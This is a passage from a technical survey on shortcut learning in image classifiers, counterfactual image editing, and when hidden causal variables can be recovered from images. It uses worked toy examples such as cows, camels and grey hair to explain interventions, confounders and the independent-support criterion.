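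However, the original image still contains the cue, and the edited image defines the cue-free prediction. The experiment therefore relies on input edits and provides no evidence that they fail. But it is relevant to tests that alter a network's internal values, because finding no effect at a late layer doesn't show that the network ignores the cue.

Wang and Lu also tried removing the cue from test images as a remedy. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, averaged over two networks, from 75.8 to 85.7 per cent, but replacing internal values at a well-chosen layer raised it to 93.8 per cent. Editing the images also lowered average accuracy from 96.8 to 94.1 per cent, perhaps because it damaged them or removed useful evidence.

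### Retraining on edited images

Alavi compared exact edits, which reassemble an image from its original parts, with edits made by a text-guided generator. On Waterbirds, an exact edit puts the same cut-out bird on another background. UrbanCars has two shortcuts, the background and an accompanying object. In Spawrious, the classes are associated with locations. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

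| | Ordinary training | Exact edits | Generated edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 94.0% | 80.0% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 94.1% | 72.0% |
| Spawrious (one-to-one version) | 55.1% | – | 73.2% |
| CelebA | 44.8% | – | 42.8% |

The generated edits damaged the object in at most 0.3 per cent of cases where the true outline was known. But they often failed to change the shortcut. Only 14 to 43 per cent of the edits that passed an automatic check switched the background to the other type. *Improving Diffusion-Based Augmentation for Data-Scarce Image Classification* (2026) reports that worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose only from 41.5 to 41.9 per cent.

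Even perfect edits can make some images harder to classify if they target only one of several shortcuts. Suppose a bird's shape agrees with the label in 90 per cent of training images, its background in 92 per cent and a watermark in 80 per cent, independently of one another given the label. An ideal classifier adds their log-odds, which are 2.20, 2.44 and 1.39. For a waterbird on land with the watermark typical of waterbirds, the total is 2.20 − 2.44 + 1.39 = 1.15, so the classifier is correct. If edits randomise the watermark in the training images, a classifier trained on them will not use it, and will misclassify the same bird because the total is now 2.20 − 2.44 = −0.24.

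Alavi proves that in this simple model, covering another shortcut can harm particular groups but never the worst one. A version of Waterbirds with added watermarks showed the same pattern. Randomising the background lowered accuracy on birds with only the "wrong" watermark from 97.3 to 93.5 per cent, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5 to 93.4 per cent. Randomising both the background and the watermark raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2 per cent.

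Mistaken edits can do more harm. When the edits targeted only the background and 5 per cent of the edited training images showed a bird of the other class under the old label, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4 to 63.4 per cent. From such images, the network learns that the bird is an unreliable guide to the label, while the watermark still agrees with the label.

Xing and colleagues had more success with their specialised generator. Under the strongest correlation, adding X-rays with an altered view to the training data reduced the share of predictions that depended on the view from 59.3 to 11.5 per cent. Part of such an improvement could come simply from more varied images. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) controls for this by comparing a teacher who accepts or rejects each generated image with one who decides at random.

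### What else should change?

If an editor makes a young man look old, should his hair turn grey? Pan and Bareinboim (2024), in *Counterfactual Image Editing*, prove that images and labels almost never determine the answer to such questions. In their invented population, 40 per cent of old people and 20 per cent of young people have grey hair. Three models fit these data but disagree about a young man whose hair is not yet grey:

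| How people get grey hair | Chance that his hair turns grey |
|---|---|
| A hidden factor determines age and influences hair, and age itself has no effect | 0 |
| Age affects hair, and being grey when young is unrelated to being grey when old | 0.4 |
| Age affects hair, everyone who is grey when young stays grey, and a quarter of the others turn grey | 0.25 |

A causal graph in which age affects hair, with no hidden common cause, rules out the first model. The other two have the same graph. They also predict the same result for an experiment that made a random group of people old, which is that 40 per cent of the group would have grey hair. They differ in which people turn grey. That question belongs to the third, counterfactual layer of Pearl's hierarchy, because nobody can observe the same person both young and old at the same moment.

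The data and graph do limit the answer to between 0.25 and 0.5. The lower bound holds if everyone who would be grey when young would also be grey when old. The additional 20 per cent of the population who would be grey when old must then come from the 80 per cent who would not be grey when young, which gives 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The upper bound holds if everyone who would be grey when old comes from that 80 per cent, which gives 0.4/0.8 = 0.5.

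Pan and Bareinboim offer a weaker guarantee based on such bounds. The user lists the labelled features that matter. If the generator fits the observed data and respects the causal graph, the probabilities that those features change fall within the tightest bounds that the data and graph allow. In the example, the man must remain a man, because age does not affect gender in the graph, and his hair must turn grey with a probability between 0.25 and 0.5. An editor that never turns hair grey fails this standard. The guarantee does not cover unlabelled features, such as whether he smiles.

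They tested their method on images of coloured digits, some with a blue bar at the top. The digit affects whether the bar appears but not the colour. When the method changed a red 3 with a bar into a 6, it kept the colour and removed the bar with a probability within the bounds (at least 0.66). Three other methods gave results outside the bounds. Text-guided editors usually have no explicit causal model of the features, as *Causal-Adapter* (2025) notes, so nothing ensures that their edits stay within such bounds.

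Stronger assumptions can reduce the range to a single answer. If ageing never removes grey hair, the probability is exactly 0.25, but neither the recorded data nor an experiment on age could confirm that assumption. De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025) use a related idea for whole images in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, and give conditions under which exactly one mapping preserves rank order.

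This limit matters less for testing whether a classifier relies on the background, because the tester wants everything else to stay fixed. It matters for predicting how a patient's X-ray would look if the patient were older, because the prediction must include the other effects of age.

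## When can the hidden variables behind images be recovered?

Someone rendering a hare or a teapot can change the image's hidden variables directly, but changing those of a photograph requires first inferring them from the pixels. Any collection of images is compatible with many sets of hidden variables, including sets in which every variable combines information about the animal and the ground.

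### Size and colour, or two mixtures of them

Suppose two hidden variables produce every image in a collection, the animal's size S and the ground's colour C, which runs from sandy to green. They are independent, and each has a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with average 0 and variance 1). Now rotate the plane of sizes and colours by 45 degrees:

```
A = (S + C) / √2
B = (C − S) / √2
```

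A and B also have standard normal distributions. Their covariance is (variance of C − variance of S) / 2 = 0, which for normal variables like these means that they are independent. If g is the mixing function that turns size and colour into pixels, then

```
g'(A, B) = g( (A − B)/√2, (A + B)/√2 )
```

turns A and B into exactly the same pixels. The images therefore fit both descriptions equally well. Raising A makes the animal bigger and the ground greener, while raising B makes the ground greener and the animal smaller. A network that finds A and B has found two independent numbers that together determine every image, but neither helps anyone remove the ground. Deleting B leaves A, which has a correlation of 0.71 with the size and 0.71 with the colour.

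The rotation can't be detected because two independent standard normal variables form a round cloud of points, which keeps its shape when rotated. If size and colour were uniform instead, the points would fill a square, and rotating it would give a diamond. An extreme value of A would then force B to be near the middle, so A and B would no longer be independent. When the mixing function is linear, this dependence is enough to recover independent variables that are not normally distributed, a classical result of independent component analysis.

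A nonlinear mixing function removes the clue. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, give a recipe that works for independent variables with any continuous distribution:

1. Replace each variable by its percentile.
2. Convert each percentile into the corresponding value of a standard normal variable.
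3. Rotate, as above.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1.

If size and colour are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a transformation based on a rotation can turn a size of 0.9 and a colour of 0.5 into 0.82 and 0.18. The new variables have the same joint distribution as the old ones, but each depends on both size and colour. There are infinitely many such transformations, one for each suitable rotation. No method can determine from images alone which set of variables produced them. Locatello and colleagues credit Hyvärinen and Pajunen with a similar result from 1999, and see their own contribution as explicitly constructing variables that are completely mixed.

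*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that more images do not help, because the two models produce the same distribution of images. But it also points out that the theorem allows for any mixing function, while real images may have structure that makes one solution easier to learn than others. Locatello and colleagues looked for such an effect by training more than 12,000 models on seven datasets of simple images, using six methods that encourage independent coordinates. The random starting point and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they could not tell good models from bad ones without the true hidden variables.

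### A cause and its effect can pass for independent variables

Hidden variables that influence one another add a further ambiguity. The following example is from *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022), with the names of the two variables swapped. N₁ and N₂ are independent standard normal noise, and an "image" has two pixels, X₁ and X₂, each measured relative to its average.

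```
Causal model                  Independent model
Z₁ := N₁                      W₁ := N₁
Z₂ := −Z₁ + N₂                W₂ := N₂
X₁ := 2Z₁ − 2Z₂               X₁ := 4W₁ − 2W₂
X₂ := −Z₁ + 2Z₂               X₂ := −3W₁ + 2W₂
```

In the causal model, Z₁ causes Z₂. In the independent model, the hidden variables are independent and the mixing function is different. Substituting the equation for Z₂ into the pixel equations shows that both models give X₁ = 4N₁ − 2N₂ and X₂ = −3N₁ + 2N₂. So they produce the same images, with pixel variances of 20 and 13 and a covariance of −16.

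*Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) explains that the same trick works for every structural causal model. One can always write the hidden variables as functions of their noise terms and make those functions part of the mixing function. The noise terms then explain the images just as well as the causal variables do. So without further assumptions, one cannot even tell from observational images whether the hidden variables influence each other.

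### What counts as recovery

Researchers treat two solutions as equivalent if they differ only in the order and units of the hidden variables, which this kind of data cannot determine. Proving identifiability means showing that all solutions that fit the data are equivalent in this sense. If researchers also want to recover the causal graph, equivalent solutions must have the same arrows between variables after the reordering.

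Interventions on the hidden variables cannot identify them more precisely than this. von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that for any equivalent solution, every intervention on the true variables has a counterpart that changes equally many of the solution's variables and produces the same images. Because the units are arbitrary, one cannot predict the exact value that a variable will take after an intervention. But all equivalent solutions agree on a standard measure of how strongly one variable influences another, which is based on how much the distribution changes when one cuts the arrow between them.

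The theorem on augmentation recovers content as a block. Block recovery separates groups of variables but may leave the variables within a group mixed together. A block for the animal is enough for deleting the ground, but changing the animal's posture while keeping its size requires separating the variables within that block.

### How an intervention breaks the tie

In the size and colour example, suppose the animals in a second collection are more alike in size, so that the variance of S falls to 0.25 while the distribution of C stays the same. The variances of A and B then both fall to 0.625, and their correlation rises from 0 to 0.6. If we assume the two collections differ in the distribution of only one hidden variable, we can rule out A and B as the hidden variables.

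Breaking the tie between the causal and the independent model is harder, and the kind of intervention matters. A *perfect* intervention cuts a variable off from its causes and gives it a new distribution. A do-intervention is the special case that fixes the variable at one value. An *imperfect* intervention changes how a variable depends on its causes but leaves them some influence. Suppose we add two environments to the original data. In one, the variance of Z₁ is reduced from 1 to 0.25. In the other, a perfect intervention replaces the equation for Z₂ with fresh standard normal noise.

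1. *Find the cause.* Compare how common each image is in the environment that changes Z₁ and in the original data. The ratio of the two densities is

```
2 · exp( −1.5 · (x₁ + x₂)² )
```

It depends on the pixels only through x₁ + x₂, which equals Z₁. The cause is now known up to its scale.

2. *Notice what remains open.* The independent model still fits, because W₁ is the same variable as Z₁ and its variance can fall to 0.25 too. The other hidden variable could be Z₂, W₂ or some other mixture of W₂ with the cause.

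3. *Find the effect.* The perfect intervention makes Z₂ independent of Z₁. In that environment, the only combination of the pixels that is uncorrelated with x₁ + x₂ is x₁ + 2x₂ (or a multiple of it), which equals 2Z₂. The independent model fails here, because its two variables would have to become correlated.

4. *Find the direction of the arrow.* When the variance of Z₁ fell, the variance of Z₂ fell with it, from 2 to 1.25. The intervention on Z₂ left Z₁ as it was. So Z₁ causes Z₂.

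The learner does not need to know in advance which variable changed in which environment. In this linear setting, the ratio of densities depends on one combination of the pixels when the changed variable has no causes, and on two combinations when it has causes.

An imperfect intervention that changed only the variance of N₂ would not have distinguished the two models, since the same change to the variance of W₂ in the independent model would match it. If all interventions are of this kind, every causal graph fits the data, according to *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023).

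Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that the argument also works for nonlinear models with two hidden variables and any smooth, invertible mixing function. The ratio of densities again depends on the cause alone. If the ratio never levels off, as when the average of a normal variable shifts, one learned coordinate must be an invertible function of the cause. A perfect intervention on the effect makes it independent of the cause, so the other coordinate cannot depend on the cause. The hardest part of the proof concerns models in which each intervention is assigned to the wrong variable. These models fit only if the original and changed mechanisms match in a special way, which the theorem excludes by assumption.

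### Recorded side information and pairs of images

Some results use an auxiliary variable U instead of separate interventional data sets. In the size and colour example, U is the collection an image comes from. Size and colour are independent within each collection, but their distribution depends on U. Khemakhem and colleagues showed in 2020 that such side information can be enough to recover the hidden variables up to order and scale, as Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) report in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*. In the cow example, animal and ground are independent within a region, so the region could serve as U if the photographer records it. The result does not cover hidden variables that still influence each other for a given U, as when large animals trample the grass.

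Pairs of images are more informative. *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (Brehmer et al., 2022) assumes that each pair shows the same scene before and after a perfect intervention on at most one hidden variable. The learner isn't told which variable was the target, but every variable must be the target in some pairs. The noise terms of all the other variables stay the same, so any variable the intervention does not affect keeps its exact value. The pairs for each target therefore lie on their own lower-dimensional surface in the space of all possible pairs, which lets the learner sort them by target. Because the target's new value does not depend on the old scene, the learned coordinate that matches it can depend only on that variable. The learner can thus recover both the variables and the causal graph, for nonlinear models and any smooth, invertible mixing function.

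Such pairs are counterfactual data, which belong to the third layer of Pearl's hierarchy. Unlike two photographs of different cows on different days, two frames from a video of a robot that presses one switch at a time come close to being such a pair, as long as nothing else in the scene changes by chance between them.

### One intervention per variable, or two

With unpaired images, the number of interventions needed depends on how much one assumes about the hidden variables and the mixing function. Squires and colleagues assume that both are linear. Observational data and one perfect intervention on each variable are then enough to recover the variables and the graph. In the worst case, intervening on every variable is also necessary, as the two-pixel example shows when only Z₁ changes. With imperfect interventions, one can learn only whether one variable causes another, directly or indirectly.

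Ahuja and colleagues allow hidden variables with almost any distribution but assume that the mixing function is a polynomial. They first show that if another polynomial of the same degree reproduces the images, its variables must be linear functions of the true ones. For instance, if both polynomials had degree two and a learned variable contained the square of a true one, the square of that learned variable would have degree four, which is too high. They then use images in which a do-intervention has fixed one hidden variable, such as the ground's colour, and require one learned variable to be constant across these images. A linear function that stays constant while everything except the ground's colour varies can depend only on the ground's colour.

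Ahuja and colleagues note that one can also get the images for the second step without an experiment, by selecting those with a fixed background colour from ordinary data. Someone has to recognise the background colour to do this, so it helps a network learn a variable that people can already name. If the mixing function is not a polynomial, their method needs each variable fixed at many values rather than one, and it recovers the variable approximately.

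Buchholz and colleagues instead restrict the hidden variables, which must follow linear equations with normal noise, and allow any smooth mixing function that gives different images for different hidden states. One perfect intervention per variable is again sufficient, but it must leave the variable some randomness, which excludes the do-interventions that Ahuja and colleagues use. They train a network to distinguish the images of each environment from the observational ones. The best network for this task computes the ratio of densities from step 1 above, and the form of its last layer lets one recover the hidden variables and the graph.

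Without assumptions about the form of either the causal equations or the mixing function, the theorems for more than two hidden variables require two different perfect interventions on each. Von Kügelgen and colleagues also require the learner to know which environments changed the same variable. They conjecture that one intervention per variable is enough. Varıcı, Acartürk and colleagues (2024), in *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning*, remove the need to know the pairs by adding observational data. This is a substantial gain because knowing which single-variable interventions share a target amounts to knowing the targets, apart from their names, as Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025) prove in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*.

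Recovering only the causal graph of the hidden variables requires less than recovering their values too. Jiang and Aragam (2023), in *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions*, recover the graph from at most one intervention per hidden variable, without knowing how many hidden variables there are. Their method works for a restricted class of graphs and does not recover the variables' values.

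### Environments that change many things at once

Two hospitals or two farms usually differ in several hidden variables at once, and the changes rarely cut a variable off from its causes. *Causal Representation Learning from Multiple Distributions* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) examines what one can recover from such data. For n hidden variables, its result requires at least 2n + m + 1 environments that differ in sufficiently varied ways. Here m is the number of links in an undirected graph that joins each variable to its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. The learner also has to choose a solution with as few links as possible among those that fit the data.

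This recovers the undirected graph, and each variable up to possible mixing with any neighbour that is linked to all of its other neighbours. In a chain Z₁ → Z₂ → Z₃, nine environments are enough to isolate Z₂, but the coordinates for Z₁ and Z₃ may each contain some of Z₂. If there are only two hidden variables and one causes the other, the theorem requires six environments and doesn't guarantee that either variable is isolated.

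Ng and colleagues recover more, including the whole graph and the direction of its arrows, by assuming that each hidden variable is a function of its direct causes plus normal noise, or has a related form. Each recovered variable can still be mixed with some of its direct causes, but only those that also directly cause all of its effects. In the chain, their result isolates Z₁ and Z₂ but leaves some of Z₂ in the coordinate for Z₃. With two linked variables, it isolates the cause but not the effect, and the conditions require at least eight environments.

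| Result | Data, with interventions per variable | Hidden variables | Mixing function | What one recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khemakhem and colleagues | Images with a recorded auxiliary variable; no interventions | Independent for each value of the auxiliary variable | Smooth, invertible | Variables |
| Brehmer and colleagues | Pairs before and after; one perfect intervention | Any smooth causal model | Smooth, invertible | Variables and graph |
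| Squires and colleagues | Observational data; one perfect intervention | Linear | Linear | Variables and graph |
| Ahuja and colleagues | Observational data; one do-intervention | Almost any distribution | Polynomial | Variables |
| Buchholz and colleagues | Observational data; one perfect intervention | Linear, normal noise | Smooth, invertible | Variables and graph |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues, two variables | Observational data; one perfect intervention | Any smooth distribution | Smooth, invertible | Variables and graph |
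| von Kügelgen and colleagues, any number | Two perfect interventions, in known pairs | Any smooth distribution | Smooth, invertible | Variables and graph |
| Varıcı and colleagues | Observational data; two perfect interventions, pairs unknown | Any smooth distribution | Smooth, invertible | Variables and graph |
| Zhang and colleagues | At least 2n + m + 1 environments; no specific interventions | Any smooth distribution | Smooth, invertible | Undirected graph; variables mixed with some neighbours |
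| Ng and colleagues | More environments still; no specific interventions | Function of causes plus normal noise | Smooth, invertible | Graph; variables mixed with some direct causes |

"Variables" in the last column means that the hidden variables are recovered up to order and scale. For ten hidden variables, the results that use one unpaired intervention per variable require 11 data sets, those that use two interventions per variable require 20 or 21, and the theorem of Zhang and colleagues requires 31 if the undirected graph has ten links. A laboratory with a robot arm could produce data sets in which exactly one thing changes. For hospital images, the results for general environments are more realistic, but even two linked variables would require twice as many hospital systems as Zech and colleagues had in their X-ray study.

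### One principle behind many of the theorems

*Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Yao, Rancati and colleagues, 2024) argues that many of these theorems work for the same reason, although they require different data. In each case, the learner has several groups of images and knows that some property of the hidden variables is the same across certain groups. For example, in a pair of images taken before and after an intervention, the unaffected variables have the same values. In two environments that differ by an intervention on one variable, every other variable that is not one of its effects has the same distribution.

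The learner then looks for a representation in which one part has the same property in all the groups concerned and keeps all the information about the hidden variables that share the property. Yao and colleagues prove that such a representation recovers the shared variables as a block. With several overlapping sets of groups, one can recover several blocks, and if each block contains one variable, the variables are fully separated. The paper derives 30 earlier results as special cases.

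On this account, the groups do not have to come from interventions. To test this, Yao and colleagues simulated a chain z₁ → z₂ → z₃ and gave z₂ a new distribution, but kept z₃ responding to the *old* value of z₂. No real intervention on z₂ would do this. It is like brightening a lamp in a photograph and leaving the old shadows in place. They report that existing methods for interventional data rely only on the distributions that stay the same, even if no real intervention produced the data. Selecting images by background colour, which Ahuja and colleagues mention, is another way to form such groups without an intervention.

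The principle makes more kinds of data usable, but the learner must know which groups share a property. Variables that no groups share generally remain unidentified, unless they are independent of the recovered ones. Finding the causal graph requires additional causal assumptions. Someone must still decide which recovered blocks a classifier should use.

### When different hidden states give the same image

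All the theorems in the table assume that different hidden states give different images. Ahuja and colleagues point out that the problem is otherwise ill-defined, because several hidden states can produce the same image. Ordinary photographs can break this assumption. If a cow is hidden behind a barn, moving the cow a metre to the left doesn't change the picture. A small animal nearby can look the same as a large one further away.

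In one test, Buchholz and colleagues used computer-drawn images of balls, whose coordinates were the hidden variables. They excluded images in which a ball was outside the frame, because those images would not show its position. This exclusion slightly violates their assumption of normal distributions. Even so, the learned coordinates had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true ones in images with five balls. The test does not show how well their method would work when balls are missing from the image.

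A model can sometimes be identified even when the exact hidden state behind a particular image cannot. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (2024) shows this for linear models with more hidden variables than pixels, where many hidden states produce the same image. One perfect intervention on each hidden variable identifies the causal graph and the mixing function if the noise is not normally distributed, but not if it is.

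Noise in the pixels causes a milder version of the problem. Buchholz and colleagues explain that if independent noise is added to each image, one can first calculate the distribution of the noise-free images and then apply the theorem to that distribution. The mixing function is still identifiable, but a single grainy picture may fit a range of hidden states. The correction assumes that the noise does not depend on the scene, which is false for a camera that produces more grain in the dark.

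The theorems based on several environments also assume that the mixing function is the same in all of them. A new scanner breaks this assumption unless its settings are treated as hidden variables. In that case, moving to a second hospital changes those settings and probably also the mix of patients, so the results for single-variable interventions no longer apply.

Nearly all these results also assume that the hidden variables have no unobserved common causes. In principle, one can add any such cause to the hidden variables, but von Kügelgen and colleagues warn that this can make their number very large and an invertible mixing function less plausible. In the cow example, the region affects the picture only through the animal and the ground. A cow on grass in farmland can look exactly like a cow on grass in the desert, so a network cannot recover the region from the pixels.

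## What if the hidden variables share an unobserved common cause?

A photographer's habits can link an animal to its background without appearing in the picture. Suppose half the photographers in a collection look for cows on green farmland and the other half look for camels in sandy desert. Each photographs the usual animal 95 per cent of the time and, independently, the usual ground 95 per cent of the time. The animal's shape and the ground's colour then match in about 90 per cent of the pictures, which show either a cow on green or a camel on sand. As with the region in the earlier cow example, adding the habit to the hidden variables does not help, because a network cannot recover it from the pixels.

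Similar correlations occur even between features that are easy to define. *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of bananas, which are more often yellow than red.

### Where the proofs fail

Many recovery theorems rely on the ratio of the hidden variables' densities in two environments. Without unobserved common causes, each density is a product of factors, one for each variable's distribution given its direct causes. An intervention on one variable changes only that variable's factor, so the others cancel and the ratio depends only on the changed variable and its direct causes.

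If an editor tosses a coin to decide which animal the photographers look for, but lets them choose the ground out of habit, the editor is making a perfect intervention on shape.

| Picture | Original collection | After the intervention on shape | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on green | 45% | 25% | 0.56 |
| Cow on sand | 5% | 25% | 5 |
| Camel on green | 5% | 25% | 5 |
| Camel on sand | 45% | 25% | 0.56 |

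The ratio depends on whether shape and colour agree, although the editor changed only the shape. A learner that assumes no hidden confounder would infer that "agreement" is a hidden variable and that the editor changed it. The two collections are consistent with this, because agreement and colour are independent in both and together determine the picture.

A method that forces its coordinates to be independent makes the same mistake with the original collection alone. It has to reject shape and colour as coordinates because their correlation is 0.8. It can accept colour and agreement, because shape and colour agree in 90 per cent of the pictures whatever the colour. If someone then deletes the colour coordinate to remove the background, the remaining coordinate contains no information about the animal.

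### Requiring only that every combination occurs

Wang and Jordan, whose supervised method looks for necessary and sufficient features, also propose independent support as a criterion for learning without labels. Variables have independent support if every value of one can occur with every combination of values of the others. Shape and colour meet this condition because all four kinds of picture occur, even though two are rare.

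The criterion follows from a model in which the hidden variables do not influence one another but may share a confounder C. For shape and colour:

```
P(shape, colour) = Σ_c P(shape | c) · P(colour | c) · P(c)
```

If every possible value remains possible whatever the value of C, every term in the sum is positive, so every combination of values occurs. This condition is a form of positivity. But the theorem holds in only one direction. Colour and agreement also have independent support, so for two-valued variables the criterion accepts the wrong answer as well as the right one.

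Independent support is a more selective condition for continuous variables. In an example from Wang and Jordan, Z₁ lies between 1 and 2, Z₂ lies between 0 and 2, and all combinations occur, so the two variables have independent support. Their sum and difference do not, because a sum of 4 forces both variables to be 2 and the difference to be 0. Wang and Jordan prove that if two representations contain the same information and the values of each fill a rectangular box, then under further conditions the representations differ only in the order and units of their coordinates.

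Those conditions matter because the percentile recipe of Locatello and colleagues also turns a filled square into a filled square while mixing the variables. The theorem excludes this recipe by requiring a smooth conversion between the two representations, and the recipe's conversion is not smooth at the corners of the square. The guarantee therefore depends on extreme combinations of values, some of which are very rare when the variables are strongly correlated.

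Wang and Jordan measure violations with the independence-of-support score (IOSS):

1. Rescale each coordinate to run from 0 to 1.
2. Draw many random points from the box of all combinations.
3. For each point, find the distance to the nearest image in the representation.
4. Take the largest of these distances.

A score of 0 means the images fill the box. The score can be used to test a finished representation or as a penalty during training.

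Now suppose nobody photographs a camel on green. If cow and green are coded as 1 and camel and sand as 0, the missing combination is (0, 1). The nearest pictures are at a distance of 1, so the true variables get a score of 1, and a training penalty on this score would push the network away from the true variables. No other pair of two-valued coordinates that distinguishes the three remaining kinds of picture would score better, because three kinds cannot fill the four cells of a two-by-two grid.

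The theorem still holds, but its positivity condition does not, and the reason cannot be determined from the score alone. In Wang and Jordan's example, rabbits and the sea never appear together, which they attribute to a causal link, since rabbits cannot swim. But the combination would also be missing if photographers who like rabbits never went to the coast, or if the collection were too small.

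In a test on four sets of simple images with strongly correlated features, IOSS gave the true features a better score than a mixed version in 89 to 99.8 per cent of cases. A standard measure of statistical dependence did so in 7 to 86 per cent. The researchers made the mixed versions by applying random polynomials to the true features, which usually distorts the box. Mixtures that still fill a box could therefore be much harder to detect.

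Requiring every combination of values also becomes unrealistic as the number of variables grows, since twenty binary variables have over a million combinations. Roth and colleagues therefore check only pairs of variables, which leaves 760 combinations. They tested their penalty on Shapes3D, a set of computer-drawn objects in a room. Their score reaches 100 when each coordinate tracks a single hidden variable. A standard method that favours independent coordinates scored 70.7 when the variables were independent and 38.0 when one variable was correlated with all the others. Adding the penalty raised these scores to 91.2 and 63.5.

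The penalty helped in both cases, but scores were still almost 28 points lower when the variables were correlated. One reason may be that some combinations were possible in theory but almost never occurred. The formula used to create the correlations made opposite extremes of two linked variables about 270,000 times less likely than matching values. Unlike in the photographer example, the variable linking the others was also visible in the images.

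### Splitting the images by a recorded confounder

If someone records the photographer's habit, we can look for coordinates that are independent within each group of photographers, as *C-Disentanglement* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) proposes. Among the farmland photographers, 95 per cent of the animals are cows and, independently, 95 per cent of the backgrounds are green, so the method can accept shape and colour as coordinates. It can also reject the pair colour and agreement, because 95 per cent of the green pictures agree but only 5 per cent of the sandy ones do.

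The user must choose labels that cover every confounder and take a finite number of values. The labels must not be effects of the hidden variables, such as a magazine's choice of pictures, because splitting the images by such labels could create a correlation through selection. The method also assumes that the hidden variables do not cause one another.

When labels are incomplete, variables that share an unrecorded cause can stay entangled. Liu and colleagues give the example of fruit whose colour, shape and size depend on its type and place of origin. Labels that cover only part of this information may separate size from shape but leave both entangled with colour. Liu and colleagues argue informally that partial labels still help, because they relax the requirement that all the variables be independent.

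Even complete labels do not guarantee a unique answer. Liu and colleagues implement a version in which the coordinates within each group are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and only the means differ between groups. Rotating all the groups together preserves these properties, so the learned variables could still be mixtures of the true ones. Theorems that use a recorded auxiliary variable avoid this by requiring the distributions to differ in more ways.

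On Shapes3D, where red objects were linked to cubes in half the training images, the method's coordinates matched the true variables better than those of six other methods (31.9 against 26.8 for the next best). The method also had better results on the CelebA photographs, where the label was whether the person wore glasses. Glasses are not a plausible common cause of other facial features, so those results are only weak evidence that the method removed confounding.

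### Using a known graph

The method in *Disentangled Representation Learning in Non-Markovian Causal Systems* (Li, Pan and Bareinboim, 2024) works without a record of the confounder. "Non-Markovian" here means that hidden common causes may link the variables. The user must know the causal graph of the hidden variables, including which pairs share an unobserved cause. The data sets must differ in sufficiently varied ways, and the user must know which mechanisms differ between them. The mixing function must be invertible and the same in every data set, and the confounders may affect the image only through the hidden variables.

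The method then works out which variables can affect the ratio of densities between two data sets:

1. Start with the variables whose mechanisms differ.
2. Add every variable connected to them by a chain of unobserved common causes.
3. Add the direct causes of all these variables.

Variables that a comparison does not involve cancel out. If each variable in a group can be assigned a different comparison that involves only variables in that group, the learned coordinates for the group contain nothing from outside it.

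One of their example graphs has four variables, which in a photograph could be:

```
light → animal ↔ ground → dust
```

The time of day affects the light and, through it, which animals are out. Dry ground produces dust, and the double arrow stands for the photographer's habits. Suppose we have the original pictures and three more collections, with imperfect interventions on the light, the animal and the ground respectively. Changing the light affects only the factor for light, so its coordinate can be isolated. Changing the animal or the ground involves light, animal and ground together. The coordinates for animal and ground therefore contain no dust, but each may still contain the other and some of the light. The coordinate for dust may contain all four variables.

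Perfect interventions can separate the ground from the other hidden variables. Suppose someone chooses the ground at random in two collections, making it green half the time in one and 80 per cent of the time in the other. The photographer's habits then no longer influence the ground. Green pictures are 1.6 times as common in the second collection as in the first, and sandy ones 0.4 times as common, whatever the animal, so the ratio depends only on the ground. Li and colleagues confirmed in simulations that two different perfect interventions on this variable isolate it despite the confounder.

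Separation can also be one-way. The coordinate for the background may contain no information about the animal while the coordinate for the animal still contains information about the background. Deleting the background from the representation would then require removing it from the animal's coordinate too.

Knowing the graph helps even when several mechanisms change at once. If two variables both cause a third but are otherwise unrelated, five environments in which both their mechanisms change can be enough to separate them. The pair may stay mixed under the theorem of Zhang and colleagues, which does not assume a known graph. But separating them with the known graph requires the two variables to be independent once the others in the group are fixed, so this method cannot separate a pair that shares an unobserved cause.

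The criterion guarantees the separations it finds, but Li and colleagues have not shown that it finds all possible ones. A larger difficulty is that someone has to draw the graph before the hidden variables have been recovered. For hospital scans, this would mean knowing whether, for instance, disease severity and scanner settings share an unobserved cause.

### A linear result from October 2026

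Xu, Hyvärinen and Magliacane (2026), in *Causal Discovery for Linear Models with Latent Confounding*, recover the causal graph itself, including which variables share hidden causes. But they assume that the causal variables have been measured directly and that all the causal relations are linear. For two variables, the model could be:

```
X₁ := Z₁
X₂ := b·X₁ + Z₂
```

A hidden common cause makes the noise terms Z₁ and Z₂ correlated. Suppose b = 1, both noise terms have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. The covariance of X₁ and X₂ is then b + 0.8 = 1.8. A model with b = 1.8 and no hidden cause would fit the variances and covariance from this environment equally well. In a second environment, the standard deviation of Z₁ doubles and everything else stays the same. The covariance becomes 4b + 2 × 0.8 = 5.6, whereas the model without a hidden cause predicts 4 × 1.8 = 7.2.

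The general method has three steps:

1. Use the differences between environments to recover the noise terms, up to their order and scale.
2. Use the absence of causal cycles to fix the order and scale, which gives the strength of every arrow.
3. Calculate the noise terms and test which pairs are dependent. Each dependent pair shares a hidden cause.

Arrow strengths must be the same in every environment, while the noise must vary in a way that makes step 1 possible. Xu and colleagues describe four such ways. Environments can rescale the noise terms by different amounts, switch some of them off, or apply perfect interventions to them. In the fourth, the noise terms are independent and normally distributed within each environment, and their variances change by different ratios.

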